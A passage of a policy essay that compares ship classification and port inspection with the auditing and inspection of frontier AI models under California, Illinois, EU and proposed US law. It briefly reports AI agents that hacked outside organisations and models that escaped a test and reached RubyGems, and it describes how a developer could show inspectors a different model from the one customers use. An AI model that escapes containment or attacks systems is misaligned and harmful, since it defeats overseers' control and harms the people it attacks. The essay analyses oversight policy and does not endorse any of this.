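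The EU found it harder to act. Lloyd's List's *Russian class society remains EU 'recognised organisation'* reported that the register was under EU financial sanctions but still recognised because member states disagreed. Regulation 391/2009 was little help, since its grounds for withdrawing recognition concern safety, pollution, obstruction and unpaid fines. The EU instead used sanctions law, which required member states to withdraw their authorisations before 5 January 2023, as the Maltese law firm GVZH explains in *Removal of Russian Maritime Register of Shipping from Transport Malta's list*. After 8 April 2023, EU ports were closed to ships certified by the register, according to PortNews' *RS publishes statement in connection with the EU Council sanctions* (2022).

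The case shows that governments and a trade association can exclude a major certifier within weeks or months when they are determined to. It is not evidence that they would do so over careless surveys, which are harder to prove and rarely cause the same outrage. The register also stayed in business after its exclusion. Russia still accepted its certificates, and most of the Sovcomflot tankers that the United States sanctioned in 2024 later moved to it.

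A government could also misuse recognition for political ends. If an AI assessor published a damaging report about a developer that the government favours, officials might use a problem with the assessor's paperwork as a pretext for withdrawing its recognition. A duty to give reasons and hear the assessor's side makes this harder. The 2014 EU regulation, for example, lets the Commission base a fine or withdrawal of recognition only on grounds that the society has had a chance to comment on.

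### Three state laws on AI assessors

In 2026, Illinois and California passed the first American laws on who may audit frontier AI developers. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Illinois Act |
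|---|---|---|---|
| What it introduces | State designation of expert AI auditors | A public registry of AI auditors | Yearly audits of large frontier developers |
| Start | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has to act | No developer has to hire a designated auditor | Auditors must register before they offer audits of compliance with state law | Each large developer must hire an independent auditor |
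| Who vets the auditor | California's Government Operations Agency | The same agency, mostly after a complaint | The developer, within conditions set by the law |
| Main sanction | Loss of designation | Removal from the registry | Penalties on the developer of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

SB 813 comes closest to recognition in shipping. It lets California designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), when the agency writes the criteria for designation, it must at least consider whether the auditor can assess an AI system's risks and explain its methods, whether it has enough technical experts, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the control of the company it assesses.

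The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. The last ground is broad enough to cover unforeseen misconduct, but the agency could also use it against an auditor that has merely annoyed someone powerful.

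The law lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The market-rate limit should stop a developer from hiding a bribe in a generous fee. It will be hard to apply at first, because the best-known frontier assessors mostly take no fees, so there is hardly a market price to compare with. The clause also doesn't solve the problem seen in shipping, because an IVO will still want the next contract. Unlike the EU regulation, SB 813 has no explicit rule against an IVO depending on one client for much of its income, though the agency could add one to its criteria.

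Earlier drafts would have given the assessors more power. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, that could certify AI models and withdraw their certificates. According to a California Assembly analysis, a later draft would have had a new state commission write minimum and advanced standards for assessments. The enacted law includes neither the certificates nor the commission. Designation now means that California considers the auditor an expert, and the law specifies that designation is not an endorsement of any AI system.

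SB 813 is weakest on supervising IVOs after they are designated. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding. The law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of an IVO's tests or read the evidence behind its conclusions. Unless the agency adds such checks, California will rely mostly on the IVOs' own accounts of their work and learn very little about whether their conclusions are right.

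**AB 1405** applies to more auditors. From 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering first. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules that registered auditors have to follow:

- They may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
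- They may not audit something that they materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- They may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.
- The report must state what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access or evidence.

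Some of today's assessors might find these rules awkward. The first rule seems aimed at relationships like Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, and the second could stop Apollo from auditing safety training it had helped OpenAI design. The rules would apply only to audits of compliance with state law, though, so the current voluntary assessments could probably continue unchanged.

The enacted law's rule on jobs is weaker than the one in earlier drafts, which barred an auditor from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. An auditor can now apply for a job at the company within days of finishing a favourable report, and might have been thinking about a job there during the audit without mentioning it.

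The agency will depend largely on complaints to find misconduct. Anyone can report a registered auditor, and the agency may then investigate and remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. But developers have little reason to complain about an audit unless it is harsh, so lenient audits are less likely to be reported. The auditor's own staff are a better source, and the law protects them from retaliation. EU supervisors use accident records and ships' performance to help decide which classification societies need most attention, so they don't have to wait for complaints.

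Supervision also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed a 2025 version of the bill, estimated the cost to the agency at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Accenture could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might have to dismiss a researcher to pay it.

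### What Illinois requires of developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. An independent auditor must check every year whether they have done so. The audit covers the company's conduct, so a developer that faithfully followed an undemanding framework could receive a good report.

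The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. No state body approves the auditor in advance. The Act's penalties apply to the developer, so a careless auditor might lose business but wouldn't be punished under the Act.

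The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy and may see the report on request, again subject to redactions. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature may have expected officials to see some of them. But the Act gives officials no clear right to see unredacted reports, and they would struggle to supervise an auditor without being able to read its evidence.

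The penalties are small for the companies the law covers. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6 percent of such a company's annual revenue, and less than 0.01 percent for one with revenue of $40 billion. If a thorough audit costs $20 million, skipping it could be cheaper than paying for it, even if a court counts several violations. Bad publicity may well deter developers from skipping audits, since the Attorney General would have to sue them in open court.

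Illinois requires audits without vetting the auditors, while California vets auditors that frontier developers don't have to hire. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California and New York ask developers only to describe how they use third parties. In shipping, the government that requires a certificate generally also decides whose certificates count. A developer could hire a Californian independent verification organization for its Illinois audit, but it doesn't have to.

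### Whether the government or the developer should choose

All three state laws let the developer choose its assessor. Vetting limits how bad that choice can be, but the developer can still look for the most lenient assessor on the list. Suppose a state has approved ten assessors, whose chances of finding a particular serious flaw range from 50 to 90 percent and average 70. If the state assigns one at random, the chance is 70 percent. If the developer can identify the weakest assessor and picks it, the chance falls to 50 percent. To guarantee at least 70 percent while letting developers choose, the state would have to remove every assessor below that level, which might leave too few.

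Members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government a larger role. Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, and none was law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers wouldn't choose who examined them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the government would make the final decision, whoever did the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also set up evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards.

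Government evaluators don't depend on developers for their next contract, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that developers and private assessors want to hire. A government could instead assign developers private assessors from a vetted list, as Gujarat does with pollution auditors. Fathom's comparison of the federal proposals on this question is useful, but Fathom has already backed one approach by sponsoring SB 813, under which developers would choose among private assessors.

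### Are the state laws premature?

Business groups objected to AB 1405, a California bill to create a registry of AI auditors. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis of the bill. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. It warned that a registry without such standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust".

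The Chamber is right that standards are lacking, and this is a serious problem for SB 813 because the agency will have to decide who is an expert in a field whose experts disagree about methods. A weak assessor with a state designation could be worse than one without, because customers may trust it more. The objection is weaker against AB 1405's rules on independence, because checking whether an auditor has a joint business with its client doesn't require a settled science of AI safety.

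The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, replied at the hearing that business would not work without audited financial statements. But financial auditors can apply agreed accounting rules, so shipping is a closer parallel. Underwriters began grading ships in 1760, when their standards amounted to a few letters, and IMO adopted its code for recognised organisations in 2013. If governments had waited for mature standards before relying on surveyors, they would have waited a very long time, but they could have begun supervising surveyors much sooner.

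The other objection is that each state will make different demands. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, which the Trump administration strongly opposes. For instance, Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. These differences are a nuisance, but a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

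Lawmakers have also tried to prevent duplicate audits. SB 813 requires the agency to accept existing audits, where practicable, if they meet its requirements. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law once the state has found that law, including its audit requirements, at least equivalent. A single good federal system would be simpler than several state ones, but Congress hasn't enacted one.

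Developers will probably have to hire their first compulsory auditors before any state has vetted one. The first Illinois audits can begin on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for deciding how to designate IVOs. California's registry is due a year later.

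## Whether governments could inspect AI systems that enter their markets

A government that doubts a developer's auditor could inspect the model directly, as port states inspect foreign ships. Port inspection is possible because ships have to call at ports, the authorities can hold them there, inspectors can see what their colleagues elsewhere found, and the inspectors don't depend on the shipowner or the flag state for work.

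AI has no real equivalent of the port call, which brings a foreign ship within reach of local inspectors. When a French hospital uses an American model, the model can stay in a data centre in Texas, out of French inspectors' physical reach. Governments that want to inspect such models therefore need a legal right to demand access.

Governments can bar a model from sale, but this is a weaker sanction than detaining a ship. A ship held in Rotterdam can't earn money anywhere, while the developer of a model barred from the EU can still use it and sell it in every other market.

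Shared records of AI systems hardly exist yet, and they would be harder to keep than records of ships. A merchant ship normally keeps the same identification number for life, even if its name or flag changes. A developer may replace a model within months, so a useful record would have to follow the developer as well as each model.

Governments can pay inspectors who don't need a developer's business, but a government may itself have an interest in the developer's success. A port state seldom cares whether the owner of a foreign ship prospers, whereas the American government wants American developers to stay ahead. European inspectors have less reason to be lenient with American developers, though the American government may suspect Europe of using inspections to hold back foreign competitors.

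### What the EU can already demand

The EU comes closest to having a port inspector for AI. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. An inquiry can go through these steps:

1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and other information.
2. After consulting a board of member states, it may evaluate the model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole.
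3. The Commission may tell the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" and the Commission may make the provider's promises binding.
4. It may fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

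Like a port inspector, the AI Office normally starts with the paperwork and looks further if that isn't good enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then allows the Commission to demand the model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors did. These formal powers go far beyond what OpenAI has offered its embedded assessors. However, the list doesn't include conversations with staff, which may be the best way to learn what the documents leave out.

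The Commission can appoint outside experts of its own choosing. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against several of the assessors now working at OpenAI and Anthropic, who are also among the most experienced. The provider may object to an expert and give reasons, but it can't pick a replacement.

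The closest equivalent to detaining a ship is an interim order that keeps a model off the market before the Commission has finished its case. To issue one, the Commission needs evidence of a breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. A port inspector can detain a ship for a dangerous defect whoever caused it, whereas the Commission must identify a rule the provider seems to have broken. This requirement may not be much of an obstacle, because the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad.

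Exclusion from the market can cost a developer more than a fine. The developer imagined earlier has revenue of $40 billion a year, 23 percent of it from the EU, and could be fined at most $1.2 billion. If half of its EU revenue remains after the cost of serving customers, exclusion would cost it about $380 million a month, so a ban of more than about three months would cost more than the largest fine.

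So far the AI Office has mostly asked for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission then began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November it had asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed.

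The Commission has shown no public sign of using its new powers to evaluate, restrict or fine anyone. An open letter urges it to go beyond information requests and build the capacity to check what providers tell it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Four months is a short time, and a regulator should read the evidence before it bans a product. But a shortage of staff may be a lasting constraint. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report cited in Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 person-months of work. If all 40 did nothing else, they could complete 20 assessments of that size in a year. That would be enough to cover the few frontier developers reasonably well, but not to inspect every provider frequently.

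### What the British and American governments can demand

The British and American testing institutes began working with frontier models before the AI Office gained its powers, but they have weaker legal authority. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. Both have relied on agreements with developers for access. Neither began with a statutory power to demand a model or stop a release, and no later law seems to have given either institute that power.

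Developers have reasons to cooperate anyway, since a government can be a large customer and a troublesome enemy. The American government also seems to have more control than its statutes suggest. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say that a proposed requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Such pressure can work faster than legislation, but an administration can drop it just as fast or go easier on companies it favours.

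The three bills in Congress mentioned earlier would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would test the models and how a block would work.

| Bill | Who would test | How the government could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | It could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
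| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside companies, before internal or external use | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and could issue emergency orders to halt |

Under the first two bills, the government would make decisions using evidence gathered by private bodies, much as a flag state relies on classification societies. A power to block doesn't prevent certifiers from being lenient, and may even make leniency more valuable, because a favourable report could give a developer access to the whole American market. The government could counter this by choosing the verifiers itself or repeating a sample of their tests.

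The SAFE AI Act would go further than port state control, since inspectors would examine a model before the company used it internally. CAISI could also hold developers to limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would start in September 2028, and developers may have replaced their current models several times by then.

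None of the bills will be easy to pass. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the first FRONTIER Act, dated 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but he has not formally joined the revised version. Developers are also lobbying. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

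### Certifying countries instead of models

A government could also judge the country a model comes from. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), drawing partly on shipping and aviation. States would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI and create an international organisation to check whether each country met them. The organisation would certify countries, not companies or models. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that contained AI from countries that failed, or goods whose makers had used such AI. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

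IMO already audits flag states, and its aviation counterpart audits national aviation authorities. Some governments also act on judgements about how well other countries oversee their industries. The United States runs its own checks and can stop airlines from a country with poor oversight from adding flights. Port states take the milder step of inspecting ships from black-listed flags more often.

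The proposal has two advantages. A developer would gain little by moving to a lenient country if it lost its export markets as a result. The proposal also avoids much of the problem of secrecy, because foreign inspectors would examine the national regulator's laws, staff and enforcement record and wouldn't need to see any developer's model weights.

The import ban would be hard to apply, though. A customs officer can see which flag a ship flies, but can't tell by looking at a pump whether an engineer designed it with help from an uncertified model. The ban would work better for AI services and for products with a model inside, because governments could at least require sellers to declare which model they used.

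A strict import ban would also punish careful companies for their government's failings. A well-kept ship whose flag has a poor record can still unload in Antwerp if it passes inspection, but a careful developer in an uncertified country would have no similar way in. A fairer version would let the developer submit to direct inspection by the importing country, though this would again require access.

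Unequal power between countries is a more serious difficulty. Certified countries could shut out a small state that hosts one developer without losing much. They would find it much harder to refuse American models and everything that American companies make with them. The Trump administration also opposes international regulation of AI. If the United States failed the standard, the others might lower it instead of enforcing it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) discusses the related problem that strict rules discourage countries from joining a central body. Such a body can also be slow to change its rules, which is a particular drawback in AI.

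Finally, the proposal covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that civilian AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often don't publish the rules for those areas. A country could pass its civilian audit while its armed forces ran the same model with no outside check.

### A model that never leaves its developer

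A model that a company uses only internally is like a ship that never calls at a foreign port, and outsiders may not even know it exists. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

It is unclear whether the EU's powers cover models that have not been placed on the market. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Yet the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Both statements can be true of a model that a company eventually sells, since its earlier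 history then matters, but they are harder to reconcile for a model that is never sold. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts disagree on how it applies to models still in testing.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test in June and damages a company's systems in Lyon, and the developer deletes the model in July. The Commission would have no product to withdraw, but it could still argue that the developer had to report the incident. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about models that escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

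If a developer keeps a dangerous model inside the company, a foreign state can deny market access to the developer's other models. The Paris MoU does something similar when it gives a ship extra risk points because its managing company has a poor record with other ships. The AI Act is less clear on this. Article 93 refers to restricting "the model", so the Commission might struggle to ban a sound product because of a dangerous internal model. A future law could remove the doubt by extending the conditions of sale to internal models.

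The developer's home state could do much more than other governments. It could send inspectors to the company's offices, order the company to stop using a model and ask its own courts to enforce the order. Inspection of models used only inside the company therefore depends mostly on the home state, the AI equivalent of a ship's flag state. In shipping, flag states' oversight was often weak, and port inspectors had to make up for it.

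### Weights that people have already copied

If a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can download and test them without asking permission. This makes open-weight models the easiest to inspect, but they are also the hardest to keep out of a market in the way that a port detains an unsafe ship.

The EU's rules cover models offered free of charge, according to a European Commission guide, so the Commission could order a recall of such a model. But suppose people have made 100,000 copies before inspectors find that the model gives real help with serious cyberattacks. Even if people delete 99 percent of the copies in response to the recall, 1,000 remain, and the people who kept them probably include those most likely to misuse them.

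The state could still forbid hosting platforms and cloud companies in its territory to offer the model, and forbid businesses to build products on it. These bans would reduce ordinary use and accidents but do little against a criminal with suitable computers. The state could also bar the developer's next model from its market, which would deter a company that earns a lot there but not one that gives all its models away.

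A useful inspection would have to happen before a model's release, as a classification society checks a ship's drawings before the yard cuts any steel. The Commission could use an interim order to stop a release, but only if it knew about the plan and had evidence of a breach. A compulsory notice period would give it time, but would also delay harmless models, so it would make sense only for the most capable ones.

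### A service supplied from abroad

An online AI service is easier to control, because the developer can change it or switch it off. The law is also clearer, because the AI Act covers foreign providers that supply models to the EU. If a foreign developer ignores an order, the state can seize its local assets, forbid businesses to buy from it, and tell app stores and payment companies to stop dealing with it.

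Individuals can get around a ban by making their connection appear to come from another country. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in one country, $700 million of it from businesses and $300 million from individuals. If businesses obey the ban and individuals who account for half of the $300 million evade it, the developer still loses $850 million a year. A ban that some people evade can therefore put strong pressure on a company, but it protects much less against deliberate misuse, because criminals are more likely to evade it than legitimate users such as hospitals.

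Inspectors also need to know that they are testing the model customers use. A developer could give inspectors a more cautious version than it gives customers, whereas a shipowner can't swap a ship's hull between the inspection and the voyage. The Commission's right to see the weights and the computers that run them helps. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and check later whether it had changed. They would still need evidence of which copy was answering customers, and of any instructions or filters added around it.

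### Whether states could pool their results

Pooling inspection results could be even more useful for AI than for ships. A ship may deteriorate between Antwerp and Genoa, but a model with the same weights has the same flaws in both places. Its filters and other software may differ, however. Pooling would also help small markets that have little leverage alone. Ten countries that each supply 2 percent of a developer's revenue could together withhold 20 percent, nearly as much as the EU in the example above.

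Governments would be more likely to find serious flaws if each ran its own tests and shared the results than if they all relied on one country's tests. Suppose a single country's tests have a 40 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. If five countries rely on the same tests, the chance is still 40 percent. If each runs independent tests, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. The real figure would be lower because similar methods would miss similar flaws, so the countries should divide up the subjects and vary their methods. They would also need to agree on each country's share of the work, as members of the Paris MoU have, because each would be tempted to wait for the others' results.

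Confidentiality is the main practical obstacle. The Commission generally may not disclose business secrets from its enforcement proceedings, and its outside experts must protect what they see. States could exchange a shorter record of the developer, the version, the type of test, the problem, and whether the developer has fixed it. Even this would be too much to publish for some findings, because describing how a model helps with an attack may help the attacker. States would also need common definitions. Port inspectors in different European countries still disagree about what counts as a deficiency after four decades of cooperation, and AI has far fewer agreed standards.

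The British and American institutes set a small precedent by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release, a test cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties. Larger plans include an international body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway have proposed with the support of the EU and 20 other countries, and a Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. American resistance makes a worldwide agreement unlikely soon.

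The Paris MoU began with only some countries, yet it affected every ship that wanted to use their ports. A similar group of countries could start sharing findings about AI models on sale, even if the United States didn't join. If an American company kept a model for itself, the group would need American help or the company's consent to examine it. The best way to get that consent would be to credibly threaten the company's sales.
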